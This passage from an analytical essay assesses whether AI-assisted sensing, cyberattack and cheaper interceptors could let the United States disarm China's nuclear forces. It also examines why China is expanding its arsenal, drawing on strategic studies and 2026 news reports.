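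Press calculates that two Minuteman III warheads had a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now, even without the new fuze. At those rates, an attack on 200 silos, the size of force that Lieber and Press use as an example, would have left 42 intact in 1985 and would leave about eight now. A third warhead on each silo would leave one or two, if failures are independent, but the attack would need 600 warheads.

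Failures may not be independent. Washburn distinguishes random scatter from *bias*, an error that all the shots share. For example, if the attacker has the wrong coordinates for a silo, three accurate warheads will land close together in the wrong place. All of these figures also come from models, since nobody has attacked a missile silo with a nuclear weapon. The general trend is still hard to dispute, because it follows from simple geometry and from accuracy figures that have improved for forty years.

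Better accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. Press writes that US accuracy has roughly doubled twice since 1985, so a warhead with 1/64 of the old yield could do the same job. The 1/64 figure seems a little generous, since going from 183 metres to 60 is a threefold improvement and implies about 1/28, which is still a very large reduction. An accurate warhead can also destroy a silo by exploding in the air, which produces little or no fallout. Such an attack would kill far fewer people, so leaders might find it easier to contemplate.

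It is less clear whether conventional weapons could do the same. Press expects that attackers will be able to use mostly conventional weapons in the near future. Lieber and Press (2016) had been more cautious in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, pointing out that the largest American bunker-busting bomb explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, against roughly 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon. By the cube-root rule, the nuclear weapon has about four times the destructive radius, so it can land farther from the target and still destroy it, which matters if bad weather or jamming reduces accuracy. In *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, Snyder (2024) compares the ground shock from nuclear explosions and from buried conventional ones to calculate how close to a silo a conventional weapon has to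 explode to destroy it.

Almost none of this depends on today's AI. Lieber and Press credit the computer revolution as a whole. Better gyroscopes, navigation and fuzes made silos vulnerable, mostly before 2017. If AI is to change the nuclear balance by finding weapons, it will have to find hidden ones.

### Missile trucks

A nuclear explosion can wreck a road-mobile launcher from some distance away, so the attacker's difficulty is locating it. Lalwani describes how crews hide launchers under netting or bridges and in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. An attacker has to find all of them at nearly the same time, deep inside enemy territory.

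A satellite sighting of a missile truck quickly goes out of date. If the truck can drive in any direction, doubling the time since the sighting quadruples the area where it might be. Roads and mountains limit where it can go, but an attacker with a limited number of warheads may still have to bombard a large area to be sure of hitting one truck. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, even though it controlled the air.

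Sensors have improved greatly since then. Press lists radar satellites that can track moving vehicles, drones that circle for long periods outside enemy airspace, and ground sensors that recognise a vehicle by its sound or vibration. Watching continuously matters more than taking sharper pictures, because it reveals where crews usually go and lets the attacker follow a launcher after it leaves its base. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 report from the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, concludes that technology is making the United States and others increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

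These sensors produce more data than people can look at. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already has more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. The missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis told Inside Science in 2017 that the problem was whether anyone could combine the information "with very high reliability" and get it to the right people in time. AI is well suited to combining the information. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have plenty of pictures of them to train an AI on.

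Identifying launchers reliably is harder. Suppose a country has a million trucks and 100 of them are missile launchers. An AI system flags 90 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the other trucks. It finds 90 launchers, but it also flags about 10,000 ordinary trucks, far too many to attack.

Combining weak signals helps with this. If a second, independent sensor is equally good and the attacker trusts only the trucks that both flag, false alarms fall to about 100, but the number of launchers found also falls, to 81. Weighing the two signals instead of requiring both to agree would reduce this trade-off but not remove it. And if one well-made decoy fools both sensors, they are no longer independent. AI can therefore greatly reduce the search area, perhaps by orders of magnitude as Winter-Levy suggests, and still leave some launchers unfound.

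How much this threatens China is uncertain. Lieber and Press's 2017 article studied in detail how well sensors could watch North Korea's roads, but Ludvik points out that they warn in a footnote against applying the results to much bigger countries such as China and Russia. The Belfer Center brief also concedes that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

An attacker might not need to search for mobile launchers. Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, writes in the essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep theirs at known bases in peacetime. The launchers would be fixed targets in a surprise attack, so AI tracking would add little. Tracking becomes important in a crisis, after the launchers have dispersed, but the defender is also most alert then.

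### Submarines

Finding weapons is harder at sea. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers have to rely mostly on sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far, the sea distorts it, and shipping is adding to the background noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide with each other.

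The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Press concludes from this that a submarine force can go from the safest part of an arsenal to the most vulnerable without its owner noticing, since an enemy who is quietly following a submarine has no reason to say so.

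AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues. A faint sound is weak evidence on its own, but it is stronger if a magnetic sensor picks up a steel hull nearby or a radar satellite detects a slight wake on the surface. UK Defence Journal makes the optimistic case, in which hundreds of uncrewed vessels share what they detect and AI learns submarines' patterns well enough to predict where they will go next. Once a submarine is found, uncrewed underwater vehicles could follow it.

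Eli Sanchez makes the most detailed sceptical case in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, which examines quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. Of these, Sanchez finds a real improvement in detection only from using AI to process the sound that underwater microphones pick up. Even that gain is incremental, and Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are survivable today. Pimpale is more hopeful about large constellations of satellites carrying radar and lasers, but accepts that radar detects wakes only in certain conditions, that lasers need clear weather, and that satellites would show a submarine's position only briefly. Tracking it would require underwater drones, which today have limited endurance and struggle to communicate without revealing themselves.

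Sanchez's finding deserves more weight for the next several years, because Sanchez compares specific technologies with what submarines actually do. It is less informative about the 2030s, when Pimpale expects AI to have improved the drones. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that a country can also use better sensors and autonomous vehicles to protect its submarines from whatever is following them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, make a similar point about nuclear forces in general. They think new technologies could make it possible to watch mobile weapons persistently, but could also give defenders new ways to deceive whoever is watching.

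### Command networks

A country whose missiles survive still has to notice the attack, decide to retaliate and get the order to its forces. The American system for this has more than 150 parts, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars, bunkers, airborne command posts and radio links. An attacker who disabled enough of a rival's system might not need to find every missile.

Some of the network is as hard to destroy as the missiles. Winter-Levy mentions bunkers 700 metres underground that would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Knowing where these bunkers are does not help the attacker, so AI would add nothing against them. It might, however, help the attacker track mobile command posts or target warning satellites.

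Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and also the hardest to assess. AI is already good at finding software flaws, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, cites Anthropic's AI model Mythos as evidence. But even Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright. An attacker could more realistically confuse or delay it, and even a short delay could be valuable if the attacker's warheads are only minutes away.

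An attacker would have great difficulty testing its software. Trying it on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Governments can also arrange to retaliate without a working network. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if Britain has been destroyed. An attacker who relied on stopping the government from giving orders would have to be confident that such letters did not contain instructions to retaliate.

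### Interceptors

Missile defence has to find incoming warheads in space, predict their paths and hit them, usually within thirty minutes of launch. According to Pimpale's long essay, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at each missile gives about a 96 percent chance of stopping it, but uses up all 44 interceptors after eleven missiles.

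Defenders can use fewer interceptors with a method planners call *shoot-look-shoot*. They fire one interceptor, check whether it hit, and fire another only if it missed. With the same 55 percent chance and up to four attempts, this takes an average of fewer than two interceptors per missile, so 44 interceptors could defend against about 25 missiles. The method requires radars that detect missiles far enough away to leave time for a second attempt. Press, who reports that new semiconductors have made American naval radars 35 times more sensitive, thinks defences now have a real chance of "mopping up" the few missiles that survive a first strike.

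Decoys can make this calculation much worse for the defender. If each missile releases ten decoys that the defender can't distinguish from its warhead, the defender has eleven objects to shoot at instead of one. AI might learn to tell them apart from small differences in how they move or reflect radar. But it needs realistic examples to learn from, which the country that makes the decoys will try to hide. Winter-Levy adds that this country could even conduct misleading missile tests so that the other side's AI learns the wrong patterns.

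So far, AI looks like a useful addition to a defence that can stop a small attack. Stopping a large one would take many more interceptors, which Golden Dome is meant to provide, and cost would become the main problem.

### Could AI make the weapons cheap enough?

In the 2026 article, Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible, but that everything it requires has always been too expensive at the necessary scale. He compares the two sides with a *cost-exchange ratio*, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses by building interceptors, because the attacker can always add missiles more cheaply. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks a country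 with a large AI lead could reach that point by the mid-2030s. It could then build enough satellites and interceptors to make a first strike realistic, while its rival would spend more to build each new missile than that missile would cost to defeat.

The prices are illustrative. Cutting the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. The article predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold, which would bring the interceptor only to $1 million. That is the same price as the missile, before allowing for interceptors that miss. The longer essay describes savings of several orders of magnitude, which a reversal would require.

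Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and finance, legal work and other administration made up 21 to 22 percent. Most of the work in both categories is desk work that AI could plausibly do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to making and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free and nothing else changed, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

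To get to ten, manufacturing would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale argues that it could, because manufacturing includes a lot of engineering and testing, and parts are expensive for similar reasons. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. This is partly because companies make so few star trackers that they have to spread the design and testing costs over a small number of sales. A government that ordered thousands would pay less for each one even without AI.

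The rest is a forecast. Nobody has yet shown that AI can design a working interceptor at a tenth of the usual cost, and Pimpale says his longer analysis is qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret. His forecast for software already looks cautious. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently by the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress in software may not carry over to rockets, which engineers have to build and test. Pimpale acknowledges that the pace of experiments will eventually limit the pace of research.

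In the longer essay, he imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At $100,000 each they would cost $10 billion, which a superpower could easily afford, but at $10 million each they would cost $1 trillion. These totals exclude the cost of launching and replacing them. Interceptors in low orbit also circle the Earth, so only some would be in range of a launch site at any moment. Comparing the price of one interceptor with that of one missile therefore makes defence look cheaper than it would be.

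The argument also depends on one country being far ahead in AI. If China and the United States both had good AI, missiles and decoys would get cheaper along with interceptors, and the ratio of their costs might hardly change. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build a disarming capability after gaining a sufficient lead, but puts the current American lead at about seven months. He thinks the lead could grow, because AI increasingly helps to develop better AI and governments may guard AI secrets more closely. The mid-2030s date depends on the lead growing, which is possible but not certain.

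### What an AI lead would be worth

Many people in the AI industry expect the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, to dominate the others. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the value of getting AGI first depends on whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence. If it doesn't, the first country to get it may become much richer and better armed but still cannot conquer a country that could destroy its cities. For example, Winter-Levy puts the American economy at around fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still has limited power to coerce Russia on issues it considers vital.

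If AGI does break deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect greater danger, because countries that feared losing their arsenals might let more people order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps telling them not to. They doubt that disarming a nuclear power would be easy, even for AGI, because nuclear weapons are old technology, many parts of an arsenal have no network connection to hack, and better software cannot change how sound travels through seawater. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since people often underestimate what AI can do.

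*Against racing to AGI* argues that "losing the AGI race loses much of its anticipated horror" if the winner cannot dominate everyone else. A government that believes its missiles will survive therefore has less reason to rush, while one that expects AI to expose them has a strong reason to catch up, or to build more missiles in the meantime.

AI could weaken deterrence gradually, although Goldstein and Salib treat deterrence as either holding or failing. Green's account of the 1970s suggests that partial progress toward counterforce also matters. An AI system that found most of China's launchers would probably not make a first strike attractive, but Chinese planners would still have to respond to it.

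An AI lead would still have value even if nuclear arsenals stayed secure. Nuclear weapons did not let the United States stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine was not believable. Goldstein and Salib think the same would be true of Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If China won the AI race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it might no longer be able to win a conventional war near China's coast.

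## Could an AI-assisted first strike disarm China?

To disarm China, an attack would have to destroy almost every weapon that could reach the United States, and do it at almost the same moment. If the attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of complete success, the attack would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher. The acceptable chance of missing any particular launcher is roughly the acceptable chance of overall failure divided by the number of launchers, which here is 10 percent divided by 100, or 0.1 percent.

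Adding launchers therefore protects a country even if each one is no harder to find. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher has a 36 percent chance of destroying all of them if there are 20. China has 475 or so launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and even a 99.9 percent chance against each gives only a 62 percent chance of destroying them all. Some of the new silos may be empty, but an attacker who doesn't know which ones has to hit them all.

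The attacker also has to know how many launchers exist, and an intelligence agency can't count the ones it has missed. If China has 103 launchers and the attacker finds and destroys 100, the strike has failed, however good the tracking looked beforehand.

### When one mistake saves every launcher

These figures assume that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', which is doubtful if the same software searches for all of them. Suppose the software has a 95 percent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 percent chance of finding none, perhaps because Chinese crews have a new kind of netting that it can't recognise. On average five launchers still survive, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent, and if the attack fails, all 100 survive.

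A shared failure is also much harder to measure. An air force can measure how often a missile fails by test-firing it many times, but it can't test its search software against China's wartime behavior, because Chinese crews may save their best hiding methods for a war. If there is a 10 percent chance that the software has an undiscovered flaw of this kind, the chance of complete success can't exceed 90 percent, however well the software does in trials. Jamming the few satellites that supply its pictures could have the same effect as such a flaw.

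Missile defences might stop the few missiles that survived. If five survived, each with one warhead and no decoys, firing four of the 44 American interceptors at each would stop all five about 81 percent of the time, using Pimpale's 55 percent success rate per interceptor. That is much better than 0.6 percent. If each missile carried three warheads, there would be 15 to stop, with fewer than three interceptors for each, and the chance of stopping them all would fall to about 21 percent. The defence news site TWZ reports that China is deploying missiles with multiple warheads and *penetration aids*, such as decoys, which help warheads get past defences.

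### What modelling of China's forces has found

In *Living with Uncertainty*, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to examine China's ability to retaliate after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Such models generally assign attacking warheads to the defender's missiles, estimate the chance of destroying each one and count the survivors. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured".

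China was therefore vulnerable long before modern AI, and its leaders tolerated it. Wu infers that their standard for effective deterrence is very low. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls the underlying idea *first strike uncertainty*. China can deter an attack without being sure that it could retaliate, as long as its opponent cannot be confident of a completely successful disarming strike. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, the defender has a 64 percent chance of keeping at least one. Few strategists would call that a secure second strike, but an attacker would have to be desperate to accept a 64 percent chance of facing retaliation. Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter, and leaders may disagree about how high that is.

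Milne (2017), in the Princeton dissertation *Hope Springs Eternal*, appears to reach the opposite result. Milne's exchange calculations find that the United States and China are mutually vulnerable, although the United States might still be able to reduce its risk under certain conditions. The results differ partly because Milne looked at Chinese forces of about 2018. Milne also uses a different standard, under which mutual vulnerability typically arises when neither country can guarantee a successful disarming attack. A country can meet that standard without being sure that it could retaliate, so Wu and Milne may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

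Both studies predate most of China's new silos, so Wu's scenarios are a poor guide to whether the United States could disarm China in 2026. They are still good evidence of how much risk Beijing used to tolerate.

Whether missile trucks survive depends heavily on how long the attacking warheads take to arrive. In an article summarised by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), the Chinese analysts Li Bin and Nie Hongyi argued that missiles fired from submarines close to China arrive sooner, which reduces the trucks' effective mobility. If a truck starts driving at 60 kilometres an hour when the attacker launches, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after 30 minutes, or within 10 kilometres after 10 minutes. If one warhead wrecks any truck within 3 kilometres, covering the larger circle takes about 100 warheads and the smaller one about 11.

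Destroying 100 trucks would take about 10,000 warheads with the longer flight, far more than the United States owns, and about 1,100 with the shorter one. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 new silos would add 640 to the lower figure, for a total of 1,740. That is nearly all of the deployed American warheads and would leave almost none to deter Russia. The attacker could save warheads by ignoring places without roads, but would need extra ones because the circular areas they destroy must overlap to leave no gaps.

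These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit Li's conclusion in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) about the DF-31, a Chinese missile carried by truck. Li thought the missiles might not survive a nuclear attack because the American arsenal was so large, but doubted that a proposed network of American radar satellites could track them persistently if China took simple countermeasures.

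AI could change that by locating each truck when the attack began. But the trucks would keep moving while the warheads were in flight, and an ordinary ballistic warhead cannot turn to follow them. To benefit fully from AI tracking, the attacker would need weapons that can change course after launch, or armed drones already deep inside China.

### Submarines over the next twenty years

The best evidence that hidden forces can be found comes from the Cold War. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much more successfully than most scholars had believed.

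It is less clear how far this history applies today. Ludvik notes that secrecy about modern submarines forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data in their 2017 article. The data show how vulnerable submarines once were and could become again, but not how vulnerable they are now. The two sides continued the wider argument in a published correspondence, *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2018).

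Chinese submarines have some of the old Soviet weaknesses. According to Stefanick, they are easier to detect than American ones, and their bases are close to the territory of American allies and partners, who can watch them leave. China therefore keeps them near home, probably in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, where it can protect them with aircraft, attack submarines, mines and fixed sensors. Naval planners call such a protected area a *bastion*, a term from the Cold War, when the Soviet navy did the same.

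Bastions do not guarantee the safety of missile submarines. In 1986 the US Navy said publicly that its attack submarines would enter the Soviet bastions and hunt missile submarines from the start of a war. At the time it had 39 attack submarines in the Pacific and 57 in the Atlantic. By 2022 it had only 50 in total, about half in the Pacific, and in a war with China it would also need them to sink ships and strike targets on land.

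Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation "over the next 20 years and beyond", for two main reasons. The first is that better software can't fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. A detector set to pick up fainter sounds also picks up more whales, ships and waves. The distance at which one submarine can hear another appears to be shrinking despite better signal processing.

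Stefanick's other reason is that each side will improve its sensors at roughly the same pace, and that sensors are easier to install and maintain near home. China can lay microphones in the South China Sea more easily than the United States can.

Sanchez is even more confident, thinking it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge "in the coming decades". A longer summary of the study, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains why most of the new sensors disappoint. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection today, while satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future. The assessment of lasers contradicts Pimpale, who writes that certain lasers can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface. The two may be answering different questions,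 since a laser could work in clear water under a clear sky and still be no use for searching an ocean.

Sanchez and Stefanick both rely on public information. Sanchez judges AI by results in the unclassified literature, but a navy that had made a breakthrough would keep it secret. Their physical arguments still apply to secret programmes. The assumption that China will keep pace with the United States is weaker, because it depends on how AI develops in both countries.

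### Can countermeasures keep up with AI?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, largely because the defender would respond at every stage. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam an opponent's signals or feed its sensors false data. It can also sabotage sensors in contested waters, where a network covering the oceans would need many of them. These measures don't have to work every time, because the attacker has to find every submarine, truck and silo at once. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. A Chinese submarine must carry far fewer, since arming all six with 200 each would take almost twice China's total stockpile, but even a handful of warheads could destroy several cities.

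Decoys can be particularly hard for AI to identify. Software might learn to tell an inflatable missile truck from a real one by its shadow or heat, but it would struggle with a real truck that had a trained crew and carried a sealed, empty missile tube of the right weight. Pictures of that truck would contain almost no sign that it was a decoy, so better analysis of them would not help much. The attacker would need another source of information, such as a spy or access to Chinese computers, or would have to destroy the decoys as well. Stefanick similarly argues that, at sea, there are limits to what any algorithm can extract from noisy and deceptive data.

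The main reply is that AI could improve too quickly for the defender to respond. In a *fast takeoff*, AI systems would do much of the work of building better AI systems, and their abilities would improve greatly within months or a few years. Lalwani accepts that this "could really change the calculus" for deterrence, and Winter-Levy does not rule out short periods in which one country can find the other's forces. In Pimpale's version, the country with better AI overcomes each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent the next one.

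This is a serious objection to Stefanick's forecast, which assumes that the two sides improve together. It is weaker against low-tech countermeasures, because China does not need good AI to dig more tunnels, move its trucks more often or build silos that it leaves empty. It built 320 silos within about six years. An attacker with excellent new designs for satellites and underwater drones would still have to manufacture, launch and test them, and China would probably notice thousands of new satellites.

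The objection is strongest for methods that need little new hardware, such as breaking into the computers that hold the trucks' schedules. A fast takeoff might also produce a way of finding submarines that nobody has thought of yet. The probability of that is hard to estimate, though the physics of the sea would remain an obstacle.

China could also launch its silo-based missiles on warning, so that accurate American warheads would hit empty silos. But a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

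### Would a president trust the software?

Even if the software worked, somebody would have to decide to act on it. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would probably ask how anyone could be sure, and only an attack could settle the question.

An incident in the spring of 2026 gives some evidence of how governments treat intelligence that AI has helped to produce. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a false report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel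 almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that CNN's account came from four anonymous sources. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

It is not entirely clear how much of the mistake was the AI's. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command generated the report with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Straits Times says that an analyst misidentified the cargo and that AI helped prepare the report. The AI may have made up the claim and the analyst believed it, or the analyst may have made the mistake and the AI made it convincing. All of these accounts rely on CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm one another.

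The incident supports Lalwani's doubts, since anyone who remembers it has a reason to question the next confident AI report. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can find missile trucks, because a language model that writes up intelligence is a different tool from software that compares radar images. A navy can also accept far more uncertainty when it boards a ship than a president could when starting a nuclear war.

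It also shows that officials don't always demand certainty. The military was preparing to use force against a Chinese ship on the basis of a false report, and it stopped because somebody checked in time. A nuclear crisis would leave less time to check, and checking may also get harder as AI does more of the analysis. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

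How much certainty a president would demand also depends on the alternative. In peacetime, a strike that left China with five missiles would be a catastrophe the United States had brought on itself. But suppose a war over Taiwan was going badly for China, and the president believed that Beijing was about to fire 100 missiles. The same strike might then look like a way to save 95 cities. Lieber and Press think the temptation to disarm an opponent could be powerful when a conventional war seems about to turn nuclear. But the president would have to be right that China was about to fire, and that judgement might also rest on AI-assisted intelligence.

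The historical record is mildly reassuring. Ludvik writes that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike ended in a disarming attack. Ludvik attributes this partly to alliances, moral norms, geography and the fear of conventional retaliation. Most of these factors would apply to China, which has a much larger arsenal than those small powers and could do enormous damage to American forces in Asia without using a nuclear weapon.

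For the next several years, AI is unlikely to give the United States anything like the confidence it would need to launch a disarming strike on China in peacetime. China's missile-carrying trucks and submarines are too hard to track all at once, and China has too many cheap ways to add uncertainty. The early 2030s are harder to judge, especially if one country gets far ahead in AI.

### Too weak to use, strong enough to fear

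Suppose American planners thought a first strike had a 20 percent chance of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon. No sensible president would order it in peacetime, because there would be an 80 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. But a Chinese leader who believed the same estimate would see a 20 percent chance of losing the country's whole deterrent if the United States attacked. Both governments would be right to find these odds unacceptable. Many possible forces would leave both sides dissatisfied, because an attacker wants to be nearly certain that a strike would succeed and a defender wants to be nearly certain that it would fail.

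Chinese analysts described this kind of doubt well before modern AI. Li and Nie argued that American interceptors, together with the likely results of a massive first strike, could make Chinese decision-makers doubt their ability to retaliate, but also expected low-cost countermeasures to preserve China's deterrent. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that new American capabilities might strongly pressure China to expand its forces or adopt a riskier posture such as launch on warning. Glaser and Fetter (2016) report that Washington's unwillingness to say whether it accepts mutual vulnerability adds to the distrust.

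AI makes the doubt worse because other countries can't easily observe it. Satellites can count silos and photograph submarines in port, but they can't detect an update to the software that analyses American satellite pictures. Chinese planners have to guess how good that software is, and cautious ones will guess high. The Philadelphia Inquirer (August 2026) quoted Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, saying that Chinese officials "realize there is a gap in capability" that may favour the United States. Medeiros added that they seemed more willing to discuss AI than nuclear arms or missile defence.

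Chinese leaders could also fear American overconfidence. If an AI system wrongly indicated that it had located every Chinese launcher, a president might order a strike that was bound to fail to disarm China but would still subject it to a nuclear attack. To guard against this, China would need a force large enough to deter even an American government that overestimated its AI, and that force could be much larger than the one needed to deter a well-informed government.

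Wu's findings are the main reason to doubt that this fear must lead to a build-up. If Chinese leaders still thought a small chance of retaliation was enough to deter Washington, better American tracking would worry them only once it threatened to remove that chance, and they could respond with more tunnels and decoys. Instead, they have built hundreds of silos, which suggests that they either want more certainty that they could retaliate than they used to or want the weapons for something else.

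## Is fear of an American first strike driving China's nuclear build-up?

For decades, Chinese leaders accepted a nuclear force that might not have survived an American attack, so fear of such an attack cannot by itself explain the build-up. Something must have made them less willing to take the risk, and Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, thinks it was a change in which country they saw as the main threat. On this account, China has always built its nuclear force to deal with whichever country its leaders saw that way, and after 2011 it was the United States.

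### A force built to deter Moscow

China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, after the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises had convinced its leaders that they faced nuclear threats. They did not think they needed many. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and a year later Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

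China chose its early nuclear weapons to match the threats it faced. In 1965, when it was hostile to both superpowers, it planned four missiles of increasing range. The DF-2A was for targets in the Soviet Far East and American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, the DF-3 for Soviet cities and American bases in Japan and the Philippines, and the DF-4 for Moscow and Guam. Only the DF-5 was for the continental United States. After Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969, Moscow became the main threat and Mao opened relations with Washington. China then rushed the DF-3's warhead into production before testing it fully, and its generals proposed battlefield nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion.

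China stopped enlarging its nuclear force in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and also stopped producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Zhang thinks the next big decision, which set the scale of today's build-up, came during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. China's leaders still wanted to be able to strike back reliably, but now against a country with accurate missiles, good sensors and missile defences.

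The same standard can require very different forces. Suppose China wants ten warheads to reach their targets. It needs 20 warheads if the enemy can destroy half of its force and intercept nothing, but 200 if the enemy can destroy 90 percent and intercept half of the rest. China would have to build ten times as many warheads to achieve the same goal.

A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2021) also suggests that the political situation had changed more recently than the threat to China's missiles. Chinese experts had worried for decades about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, and had consistently recommended gradual improvements, but the top leaders had other priorities as long as they saw no immediate danger from abroad.

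The evidence for the early decades is good because it includes the leaders' statements and choice of targets. The decisions of 2015–16 are recent and secret, so the claim that concern about survivability determined the size of the new force is more of an inference. A change of enemy could also explain almost any increase, whether to 400 warheads or to 3,000.

### What Xi may have wanted from a larger arsenal

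In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) dates the important decisions to about the same years as Zhang does, but doubts that the vulnerability of China's missiles was the main reason for them. Zhao thinks Xi expected the United States to resist China's rise and wanted an arsenal that would make Washington more cautious and respectful. Chinese military writings call this role "strategic counterbalance".

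Much of Zhao's evidence comes from Xi's instructions to the armed forces. In December 2012, soon after taking power, Xi told China's missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used about it. A professor at the force's command college later wrote that Xi had described the role of nuclear weapons as political, diplomatic and military, in that order. Xi also praised Russia for prioritizing its nuclear forces while its economy declined. In 2016 he called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's "great power status".

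The instructions became more urgent as relations with Washington worsened. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that China faced its worst international environment since the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and should prepare for armed confrontation with the United States. The five-year plan proposed that autumn called for a "high-level strategic deterrent", and in March 2021 Xi told the military to "accelerate" it. In Zhao's account, Xi is therefore frightened as well as ambitious, but he mostly fears American efforts to contain China or overthrow its government, and a strike on China's missiles is only one part of that danger.

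Zhao also gives reasons to doubt the military explanation. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after President Reagan announced his missile-defence programme in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty restricting such defences in 2002. American weapons have mostly improved gradually since then, so Zhao finds it hard to see why China suddenly needed three silo fields at once. China's earlier restraint counts against an explanation based only on technology, but Zhang does not offer one. Zhang would expect that restraint, because Beijing did not yet consider the United States its main adversary.

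Silos are also a poor way to counter missile defence. China could have spent the money on manoeuvrable missiles or better decoys, and Russia, which has the same worry, developed unusual new delivery systems. However, Zhao accepts that large numbers of silos can help prevent a disarming strike. The argument therefore weakens the case for missile defence as a motive but does little to weaken the case for fear of counterforce.

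Zhao finds it suspicious that Beijing did not blame Washington when foreign researchers discovered the silos in 2021. Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills, and officials later denied that China was expanding its forces significantly. A government responding to American weapons would have had good reason to say so. But Zhao also thinks Beijing denied the build-up to deflect foreign pressure and gain time, which it would have wanted to do whatever its reason for building.

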